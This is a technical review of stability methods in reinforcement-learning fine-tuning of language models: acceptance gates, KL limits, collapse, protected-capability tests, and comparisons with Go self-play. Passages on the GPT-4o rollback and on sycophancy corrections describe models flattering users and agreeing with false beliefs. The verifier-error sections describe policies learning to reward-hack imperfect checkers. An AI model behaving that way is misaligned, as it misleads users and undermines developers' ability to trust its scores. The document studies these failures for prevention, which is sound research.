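Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction is optimal but don't test it. Earlier work by others found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling. To apply the correction, developers have to detect both a user's false belief and the model's agreement with it, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical. A single penalty for all prompts only keeps average agreement from rising, so agreement may still rise on some topics.

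### Collapse within a round

In Lin's study of programming problems, the reward correctly identified working code, but the gate ran too late. In a single 200-step run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 (the share of attempts that solve a problem) rose from 25 to 81 per cent, then fell almost to zero. Lin found smaller rises and falls in repeated runs at both model sizes.

The fall was usually abrupt. In ten rounds of 20 steps without extra control, 78 per cent of the drop from the peak happened in a single step, on average. Lin defines collapse as starting when pass@1 falls below 30 per cent of its peak, which happened around step 17.

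Lin tested how much the starting checkpoint mattered by training for 20 more steps from three points in the 200-step run. Training from step 50 ended at 81 per cent, from step 100 at 77 per cent, and from step 150, after the collapse, at zero.

KL penalties did not prevent the collapse. The next table gives pass@1 at the end of three consecutive rounds of 50 steps:

| KL penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
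|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| Weight of 0.05 | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Weight rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Every round peaked at 94 per cent or higher before it fell. Lin suggests that the penalty made recovery harder by pulling the policy towards the damaged model from the previous round. That can't explain the collapse in round 1, when no damaged model existed. The table also has no error bars, so it is weak evidence that using a penalty does worse than using no penalty.

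### Would a hard KL limit have worked?

The failure of a KL penalty doesn't show that a hard limit would fail. With a penalty weight of 0.05, pass@1 fell from 25 to 7 per cent in round 1. The KL divergence from the starting model began at zero and can't be negative, so a smaller penalty can't have offset the lost reward. Training therefore lowered its own objective instead of increasing both the reward and the divergence, and a penalty can't reject an update that lowers the objective.

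A hard limit can reject one, but its effect depends on the reference. The KL divergence between two policies' responses is at least as large as the divergence between their success rates on the same problems. This gives a minimum for each change in the long run, taking "almost zero" as 1 per cent:

| Change in pass@1 | Reference | Minimum KL divergence per response |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 81% | Original model | 0.69 nats |
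| 25% to 1% | Original model | 0.24 nats |
| 81% to 1% | Step-50 checkpoint | 1.59 nats |

A KL limit measured from the original model has to be at least 0.69 nats to allow the improvement, and the collapsed model could also be within that limit. A limit of 0.1 nats from the step-50 checkpoint would have kept pass@1 at about 62 per cent or higher, but the developers would need scores from during the round to know that this was the checkpoint to protect. A limit on each step could block a sudden drop without those scores, but a series of smaller steps could still add up to the same drop.

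These are minimum values. The main results include no KL measurements and no runs with a hard limit, so it is unknown whether a practical limit would have stopped the collapse, or whether it would also have blocked the early improvement.

### The gate, early stopping and GRPO

Adding GRPO to Lin's earlier results shows that the best choice depended on model size. The table gives final pass@1 after ten rounds, with "early stopping" for the method that kept each round's best checkpoint:

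| Control | 3B, REINFORCE | 3B, GRPO | 7B, REINFORCE | 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Gate between rounds | 9.5% | 4.7% | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| Early stopping | 8.2% | – | 22.2% | 17.0% |

On the smaller model, the gate had the highest average. It did better than REINFORCE with no control in four of five paired runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain was 0.4 to 8.9 points. On the larger model, early stopping and GRPO both averaged much higher than the gate.

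GRPO didn't prevent the falls within rounds. On the larger model, the average drop from peak to end was 16.5 points with GRPO and 17.6 with REINFORCE. More of the improvement carried over to later rounds with GRPO than with REINFORCE. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave small gains in two of three runs, but the third fell to zero in the final round after reaching 65 per cent in round 7.

A comparison with the original 7-billion-parameter model would have shown that training lowered its score on one held-out set of Python problems, with or without a gate. The original scored 25.0 per cent. After five rounds, the average was 20.0 per cent with a gate and 12.3 per cent without one. On another set of Python problems, the models trained with the gate did worse than those trained without it, scoring 26.8 per cent against 41.5 per cent. Whether a gate seems useful can therefore depend on the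 choice of test set.

### Separate limits for protected capabilities

An average score can rise while one important ability gets worse. SAGE, which gives failures on previously solved items extra weight, reduces this risk, but doesn't guarantee that coding, for example, stays above a certain level. Developers can instead choose a set of protected capabilities and limit the loss on each one. Lin states the condition as

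$$\Pr(\Delta_j < -\varepsilon) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every protected capability } j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in capability $j$, $\varepsilon$ the largest tolerable loss and $\alpha$ the acceptable risk of a greater loss. Lin proposes the condition for choosing the next training strategy from records of past results, but developers can also apply it to a finished candidate.

Suppose the incumbent and candidate answer the same coding prompts, and the candidate scores 0.5 points lower. The developers accept an update if the estimated probability of a loss greater than 2 points is at most 5 per cent. If the standard error is 0.6 points, that probability is 0.6 per cent and the candidate passes. If the standard error is 1.4 points, the probability is 14 per cent and the candidate fails with the same score. Both probabilities use a normal approximation and assume no prior expectation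 about the change.

The tests must be precise enough for every capability. If the models disagree on 10 per cent of prompts and the tolerated loss is 2 points, a candidate with no real change needs about 1,550 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the test for one capability. With ten independent tests of that size, it would pass all of them only 11 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80 per cent takes about 3,350 prompts per capability, or 33,500 per candidate. Halving the tolerated loss to 1 point would quadruple the number of prompts.

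Testing more capabilities doesn't require a stricter $\alpha$ for each test, because a candidate that has lost too much coding ability can be accepted only if it passes the coding test, whatever its other results. As with other score tests, false acceptances and losses smaller than $\varepsilon$ can still accumulate over many rounds.

Lin's experiments don't test this rule, because the gate used only pass@1 on Python problems. In one of four pairs of models checked later, the model that was better at Python was worse at C++. This suggests that a gate with separate tests could make different decisions, but not that those decisions would produce a better final model. Lin also notes that regressions in abilities nobody has chosen to protect would go undetected.

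### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 after users complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, since user ratings can favour agreement.

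The update did well on the measurements OpenAI used to judge it. OpenAI reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Internal experts also talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, adds that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that the favourable user tests persuaded OpenAI to launch. The testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy.

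A higher improvement threshold on user preference might not have helped, because users' approval was part of the problem. A separate limit on agreement with false beliefs would have targeted the failure directly, if OpenAI had built a reliable test for such agreement. The testers' doubts could also have prompted a closer look before launch.

OpenAI took 24 hours to restore the earlier model, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. Unlike a rollback during training, this one came after the regression had reached users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and system prompts, more opportunities for users to test models before release, and broader evaluations.

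## Stability against exploration

A strict acceptance rule protects the current policy, but it can also stop the policy from learning. The KL limit caps how much one update can improve the policy. If the improvement threshold is higher than that cap, no update can pass, however good the training data are.

### The largest gain within a KL limit

Suppose each response is either right or wrong. The incumbent is right with probability $p$, and a candidate raises this to $p+g$. The KL divergence between the two policies' responses is at least as large as the divergence between their success rates. For a small gain, that minimum is about

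$$\frac{g^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

If the divergence may not exceed $\delta$, the gain is therefore at most

$$g \le \sqrt{2\delta\,p(1-p)}$$

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, derives the same limit from TRPO's approximate update. In that approximation, the largest gain is $\sqrt{2\delta\,v^{\top}H^{-1}v}$, where $v$ is the gradient of the success rate and $H$ is the matrix TRPO uses to predict KL divergence. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, $v^{\top}H^{-1}v$ is at most $p(1-p)$, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward.

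With a limit of 0.01 nats per response, the largest gains are:

| Incumbent's success rate | Formula | Exact, with the candidate first in the KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 10% | 4.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 1% | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

A gate with a 2-point threshold can accept updates on the first two tasks but must reject every permitted update on the third, which is the hardest. If the KL is instead taken with the incumbent first, as in TRPO, the exact limit on improvement for the third task is 2.1 points, so the best permitted update would just pass.

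The rejection matters because later gains would have been larger. If the gate had only the KL limit and measured each candidate from the latest incumbent, the best permitted updates would raise the success rate from 1 to 2.7 per cent, then to 5.3 and 8.8, reaching 50 per cent after ten rounds. Every round after the first would gain more than 2 points, but the threshold prevents these gains by blocking the first update.

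A KL limit per token is much looser than the same limit on a whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, the policy may diverge by 5 nats over a 500-token response, enough to move the success rate from 1 to 99 per cent. But training also changes wording and style, which uses up the KL allowance without making answers more accurate.

A KL limit averaged over many prompts favours prompts of medium difficulty. Suppose the incumbent solves half the prompts 50 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent of the time. By the same approximation, the update with the largest average gain within the limit improves the first group by 9.8 percentage points and the second by 0.4.

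The KL limit also determines how much test data the gate needs. Suppose each model answers every prompt once and all prompts are equally difficult. The variance of the difference on one prompt is about $2p(1-p)$, and the square of the largest gain is about $2\delta p(1-p)$. The factor $2p(1-p)$ cancels, so detecting even the best permitted update takes about $6.2/\delta$ prompts at the error rates used earlier for paired comparisons. A limit of 0.01 nats therefore requires about 620 prompts, and a limit of 0.001 requires about 6,200, although the approximation is poor when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

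### Behaviour the policy has not sampled

Training on sampled responses cannot directly reinforce a response that never appears in the samples. If a response has probability $p$, a batch of $N$ responses misses it with probability $(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.001$, a batch of 64 misses it 94 per cent of the time, and developers need about 3,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

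More training on the same batch can't make up for good responses that the batch missed. Shu and colleagues prove that a policy restricted to the sampled responses falls short of the optimal value of the RLHF objective by at least $\beta \ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the optimal policy gives to those responses. If the samples miss a response that the optimal policy would give 90 per cent of the time, $P$ is at most 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shortfall is then at least 0.23, on a scale where a correct answer has a reward of 1.

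Sampling in several rounds can make a rare response easier to find. Suppose a right answer starts with probability 0.001 and $\beta = 0.5$. If each round finds the exact optimum and the resulting policy becomes the next reference, the probability rises to 0.007, then 0.05, then 0.29. Four rounds of 200 responses would then almost certainly include a right answer, whereas 800 responses from the original policy would include one 55 per cent of the time.

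This comparison assumes that training can make the right answer more likely before anyone has sampled it. But 82 per cent of the time, the first 200 responses contain no right answer, and its probability is still 0.001 at the start of the second round unless training on other prompts has raised it. Shu and colleagues explain such failures as drift from the exact path. They report gains from refreshed sampling, but only from single runs.

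An improvement threshold can remove the benefit even when the first round succeeds. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.007 is a gain of 0.6 percentage points, so a 2-point threshold rejects the update and the next batch comes from the original policy.

### Improvements that begin with a loss

Some changes lower the score before they raise it. Suppose a policy solves 60 per cent of problems with a familiar method. A new method starts at 50 per cent, but each round of practice adds 10 points, up to 80 per cent. A candidate that uses the new method on half the problems scores 55 per cent in the first round, 60 in the second, 65 in the third and 70 in the fourth.

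A gate that requires even a small gain rejects the first candidate. If the developers then roll back completely, the next attempt starts without the first candidate's training and fails in the same way. Liang and colleagues saw a related problem in their tolerance experiments with MIPU, where strict settings rejected many useful early candidates.

A KL limit can also block a switch to a new way of solving a problem, because the new method may require different steps from the first sentence onwards. A policy that switches gradually may spend several rounds mixing the two methods badly.

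### Stale data after repeated rejection

After a rejection, new responses still come from the incumbent policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows how much this can slow learning. The theory assigns each response numerical features, such as politeness or length, and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of them. Coverage, for which lower values are better, is the smallest $C$ such that the target policy's feature variance is at most $C$ times the sampling policy's in every direction.

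Suppose the target policy is polite in half its responses and the sampling policy is polite in 99 per cent. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, so $C$ is about 25. Most pairs from the sampling policy contain two polite responses, so judging them gives no information about the value of politeness.

Each round of DPO on fresh samples reduces the squared error to an amount proportional to $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If $n$ is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target and has better coverage, so a batch of the same size is more informative in the next round. Let $R$ bound the starting distance from the target, measured in the policy's parameters, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error the developers want. Leaving out constants, the theory gives:

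| Source of responses | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Original policy only | $C/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Latest policy in each round | The larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C$, in each of about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds |

With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first method needs 100,000 comparisons. The second needs 4,900 in each of four or five rounds, or about 20,000 to 25,000 in total. The omitted constants can be large, so these figures illustrate the growth rates and don't predict how many comparisons a real run would need.

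If a gate rejects every candidate, all the comparisons come from the original policy and the slower rate applies. But the theory doesn't require developers to relax the KL penalty. Its DPO loss uses the original model as the reference throughout, and only the policy that generates responses changes.

The paper also proposes drawing half the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to vary all the features. In theory, this method needs only two rounds and no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Building that distribution requires known features and a calculation for every prompt, which is impractical for a large language model. But developers could use a simpler mixture that includes some responses from rejected candidates or other models, so that the data keep changing while the incumbent stays in place.

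### The case for removing the KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025) removes the KL penalty from GRPO in a reinforcement learning system for models that reason at length before answering. It argues that RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour without taking it far from its starting point, but long-reasoning training can change the model's distribution greatly, so the restriction is unnecessary there. The system also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long responses, also removes the KL penalty.

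These systems still limit individual steps. DAPO keeps PPO's clipping but sets the upper limit separately from the lower one, which lets the probability of rare tokens increase more in each step. It also trains only on prompts where some sampled answers are right and some are wrong. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) agrees that removing the KL penalty encourages exploration, but warns that the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output.

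A penalty can be so restrictive partly because divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. If a model learns to check its work, and this changes a 1,000-token response by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total divergence is 50 nats. The penalty is then 5 with $\beta = 0.1$, which outweighs a reward of 1 for a right answer, but only 0.05 with $\beta = 0.001$.

An ablation in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested these two coefficients. The paper trains a "senior" model to work with a frozen "junior", which is the same model before reinforcement learning. As a comparison, the researchers trained the senior with ordinary GRPO and a KL penalty towards the junior. They measured accuracy when the senior worked alone and when the two models handed work to each other.

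With a coefficient of 0.001, the KL penalty preserved the senior's accuracy, but handovers were no more successful than with GRPO. At 0.1, the senior's output was the closest to what the junior would predict, but the senior's accuracy when working alone fell by more than five points relative to GRPO, and handover accuracy was the lowest of all the methods compared. So a low KL divergence didn't preserve the ability to work together. The experiment tested only these two coefficients, which differ by a factor of 100, so it doesn't identify the best value between them.

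Earlier results are also mixed. iGRPO sets the KL coefficient to zero to save computation, while ProRL keeps a penalty between reference resets to preserve variety. In Lin's programming experiments, penalties didn't prevent collapse.

### How much depends on the reward

A KL penalty can limit the damage from errors in the reward and protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. A reliable verifier reduces the need to guard against reward errors, but those unmeasured abilities still need protection.

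*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the first purpose for verifiers that make mistakes. In its model, the penalty pulls the log-odds of a wrong answer back towards their value under the reference. Suppose the verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. At the point where the reward and the penalty balance, the odds of a right answer equal the reference odds multiplied by $e^{(a-b)/\beta}$. Starting from 50 per cent, this gives:

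| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy, no penalty | Final accuracy, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.995% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 0% | 27% |

The penalty has little effect with a perfect verifier and lowers performance by 12 points with a noisy one that is still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. It helps only when the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer. This calculation treats all wrong answers alike, but a verifier that is accurate on average may still accept one particular kind of wrong answer every time, and a policy can learn to produce that kind.

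*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty gives only limited protection against reward hacking, because it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Hacking stays rare only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the permitted divergence is small. If the reference policy hacks 1 per cent of the time, a limit of 0.1 nats per response allows the updated policy to hack up to 8 per cent of the time, and a limit of 1 nat allows up to 36 per cent.

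Loosening the total limit on how far a policy can move from its starting point can help even when the reward is imperfect, so the reliability of the reward doesn't explain every result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that reference resets led to a significantly higher true reward than a single stage of training, even though the learned reward model gave similar scores.

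Even with an accurate mathematics verifier, developers need to guard against forgetting, because the verifier doesn't test whether the model still follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO without a KL penalty caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that removing the penalty need not cause severe forgetting. Developers still have to test the abilities they want to keep.

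A penalty is also a weak defence once a policy has collapsed. With two possible actions, its gradient with respect to the logit is

$$\beta\,p(1-p)(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first action and $\ell$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are its log-odds under the policy and the reference. Suppose the reference answers a question half the time and otherwise declines. If the policy's probability of answering falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the pull towards the reference becomes about 215 times weaker. The reward gradient also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so it nearly vanishes too.

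*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies a collapse of this kind in models that lose reward for errors and may decline to answer. A gate with rollback has an advantage here, because restoring the saved weights doesn't require a gradient.

### Go programs with and without a gate

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero offer a similar comparison for score tests. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaZero changed AlphaGo Zero's self-play only by dropping the 400-game test, with its 55 per cent threshold, and using each updated network immediately.

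*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a run of a million training steps that refreshed the self-play networks every 1,000 steps. Testing the network over 400 games at each refresh would have added 400,000 games. The training data came from the latest million positions, so a temporarily weaker network could affect only part of it.

Other programs kept a gate. KataGo, introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), requires a candidate to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current self-play network. If the games are independent, the two rules accept very different candidates:

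| Candidate's true win rate | AlphaGo Zero's rule | KataGo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| 48% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |

KataGo's rule blocks large regressions but lets most small improvements through. It also accepts many slightly worse networks, which does little harm if training soon corrects them. The test games omit several sources of randomness that KataGo uses in self-play, to reduce noise and make both networks play at their best. Developers of language models could likewise sample widely for training but test a candidate with the settings users will get.

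*Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) describes a player that uses a match of variable length to decide whether a new network replaces the old one. The match ends when a 95 per cent confidence interval for the challenger's win rate lies entirely above or below one half. If the interval narrows to less than 10 percentage points first, the old network stays. A challenger can pass by winning its first six games, while an evenly matched pair plays about 400. The paper acknowledges that repeated checks make the true confidence differ from 95 per cent.

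In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), training maximised the final score instead of the chance of winning, but a candidate had to win at least 55 per cent of 400 games to be accepted. A comparable acceptance test for preference training would use human judgements to test a policy trained against a reward model.

A newer program, QZero, tracks how past networks perform against the latest one. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) explains that this takes less computation than calculating Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. Such a record can help developers notice a regression during training.

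DeepMind said AlphaGo Zero's gate was meant to keep the quality of the training games as high as possible. AlphaZero's success shows that self-play can work without a gate, but not how much the gate helped or slowed AlphaGo Zero. Measuring that would require two runs of the same program that differed only in the gate.

Preference training may need a score test even though AlphaZero succeeded without one. The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, whereas a reward model can give the worse of two responses a higher score. A weak chatbot may also reach users, while a weak self-play network only wastes some training data.

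### Thresholds that change during training

Developers can start with a loose threshold and tighten it as training proceeds, as Liang and colleagues did with MIPU's tolerance. In LoGRA's experiments, a KL limit that fell over time had no clear advantage over a fixed one.

The best KL limit can depend on how many updates remain. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated control tasks, not language models, in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*. Their method repeatedly updates a probability distribution over possible control sequences. On a task of swinging a pole upright, with five updates per decision, a limit of 2 nats worked best. Larger limits allowed overly aggressive updates, and smaller ones needed more updates to do well.

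The threshold can also scale with the largest gain that the KL limit permits. If a gate requires 30 per cent of that gain and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives a threshold of 2.1 points at a success rate of 50 per cent and 0.4 points at 1 per cent. This rule is close to the classical ratio test, which compares the actual gain with the predicted gain. Detecting 30 per cent of the largest gain takes more data than detecting all of it, about 6,900 prompts for either task under the earlier assumptions.

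Alternatively, developers can loosen the KL limit on hard prompts. Raising the success rate by 2 percentage points requires a KL divergence of at least 0.0008 nats when the starting rate is 50 per cent, but 0.013 nats when it is 1 per cent. However, rare successes on hard prompts may be lucky guesses or reward hacks, and a looser limit would let the policy amplify them.

*Smart Picks in the Dark* provides indirect evidence for treating prompts differently. Its method, PivotTrace, estimates a problem's difficulty by counting the points where the model switches from one line of reasoning to another, which it detects as peaks in attention from later tokens to earlier ones. The method uses human labels for the hardest problems and the model's own majority answers as labels for those in the middle, and it leaves the easiest out of training. With labels for 29.3 per cent of the problems, it outperformed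 training on the fully labelled set and converged 2.75 times as fast.

This supports choosing data by difficulty but doesn't test different KL limits. The theory behind the method assumes that accuracy rises fastest when the model never succeeds, but the square-root limit allows no gain when $p = 0$.

### Diversity floors

A KL limit on each update doesn't prevent a gradual loss of variety. Suppose a policy outputs a normally distributed number, and each update halves the standard deviation without moving the mean. Each update has a KL divergence of only 0.32 nats, but after ten updates the standard deviation is about a thousandth of its original value.

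Walker and colleagues address this with a minimum entropy. Written for a reward instead of a cost, the best distribution under both constraints is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)^{\eta/(\eta+\alpha)}\, e^{r(y)/(\eta+\alpha)}$$

where $\eta$ enforces the KL limit and $\alpha$ enforces the entropy floor. If the policy has more than the required entropy, $\alpha$ is zero and the formula matches the earlier RLHF solution. Otherwise, the exponent on the old policy is less than 1, which makes its probabilities more equal. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25 before the reward changes them.

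The floor had little effect in the main experiments, where the distribution didn't collapse within the few updates allowed. It helped in a deliberately difficult example that started far from the best solution and ran for 100 updates. There, the floor kept the distribution from narrowing too soon, and the search found the solution it had missed without the floor.

High entropy doesn't guarantee useful variety. A policy that chooses evenly among a hundred phrasings of the same wrong answer has high entropy but never samples the right answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* likewise notes that the collapse it describes can occur without a loss of entropy. Developers could track the missing behaviour more directly by setting a minimum number of distinct solution methods, or a minimum share of prompts the model tries to answer. But they would have to know in advance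 which kinds of variety matter.

### Keeping rejected candidates as branches

When a candidate fails the gate, developers can keep the incumbent in use and continue training the candidate as a separate branch, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero networks that failed its test.

In the earlier example of a new problem-solving method, a branch allowed to train for three rounds would beat the incumbent by 5 points, even though its first candidate was 5 points worse. The developers would compare the two only after the third round, but would stop the branch early if the loss exceeded a set amount.

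The KL limit has to be larger for a branch that runs for several rounds. If three rounds each move the policy the same distance in the same direction, the branch's divergence from the incumbent is about nine times that of one round. A limit designed for a single round would reject the branch just as its score began to improve.

Self-play offers only indirect support for this approach, and none of the preference-training experiments described here tests it. The approach can also require substantial computation. Running four branches for three rounds each takes twelve rounds of training, and the best branch still needs a final test against the incumbent on fresh prompts.
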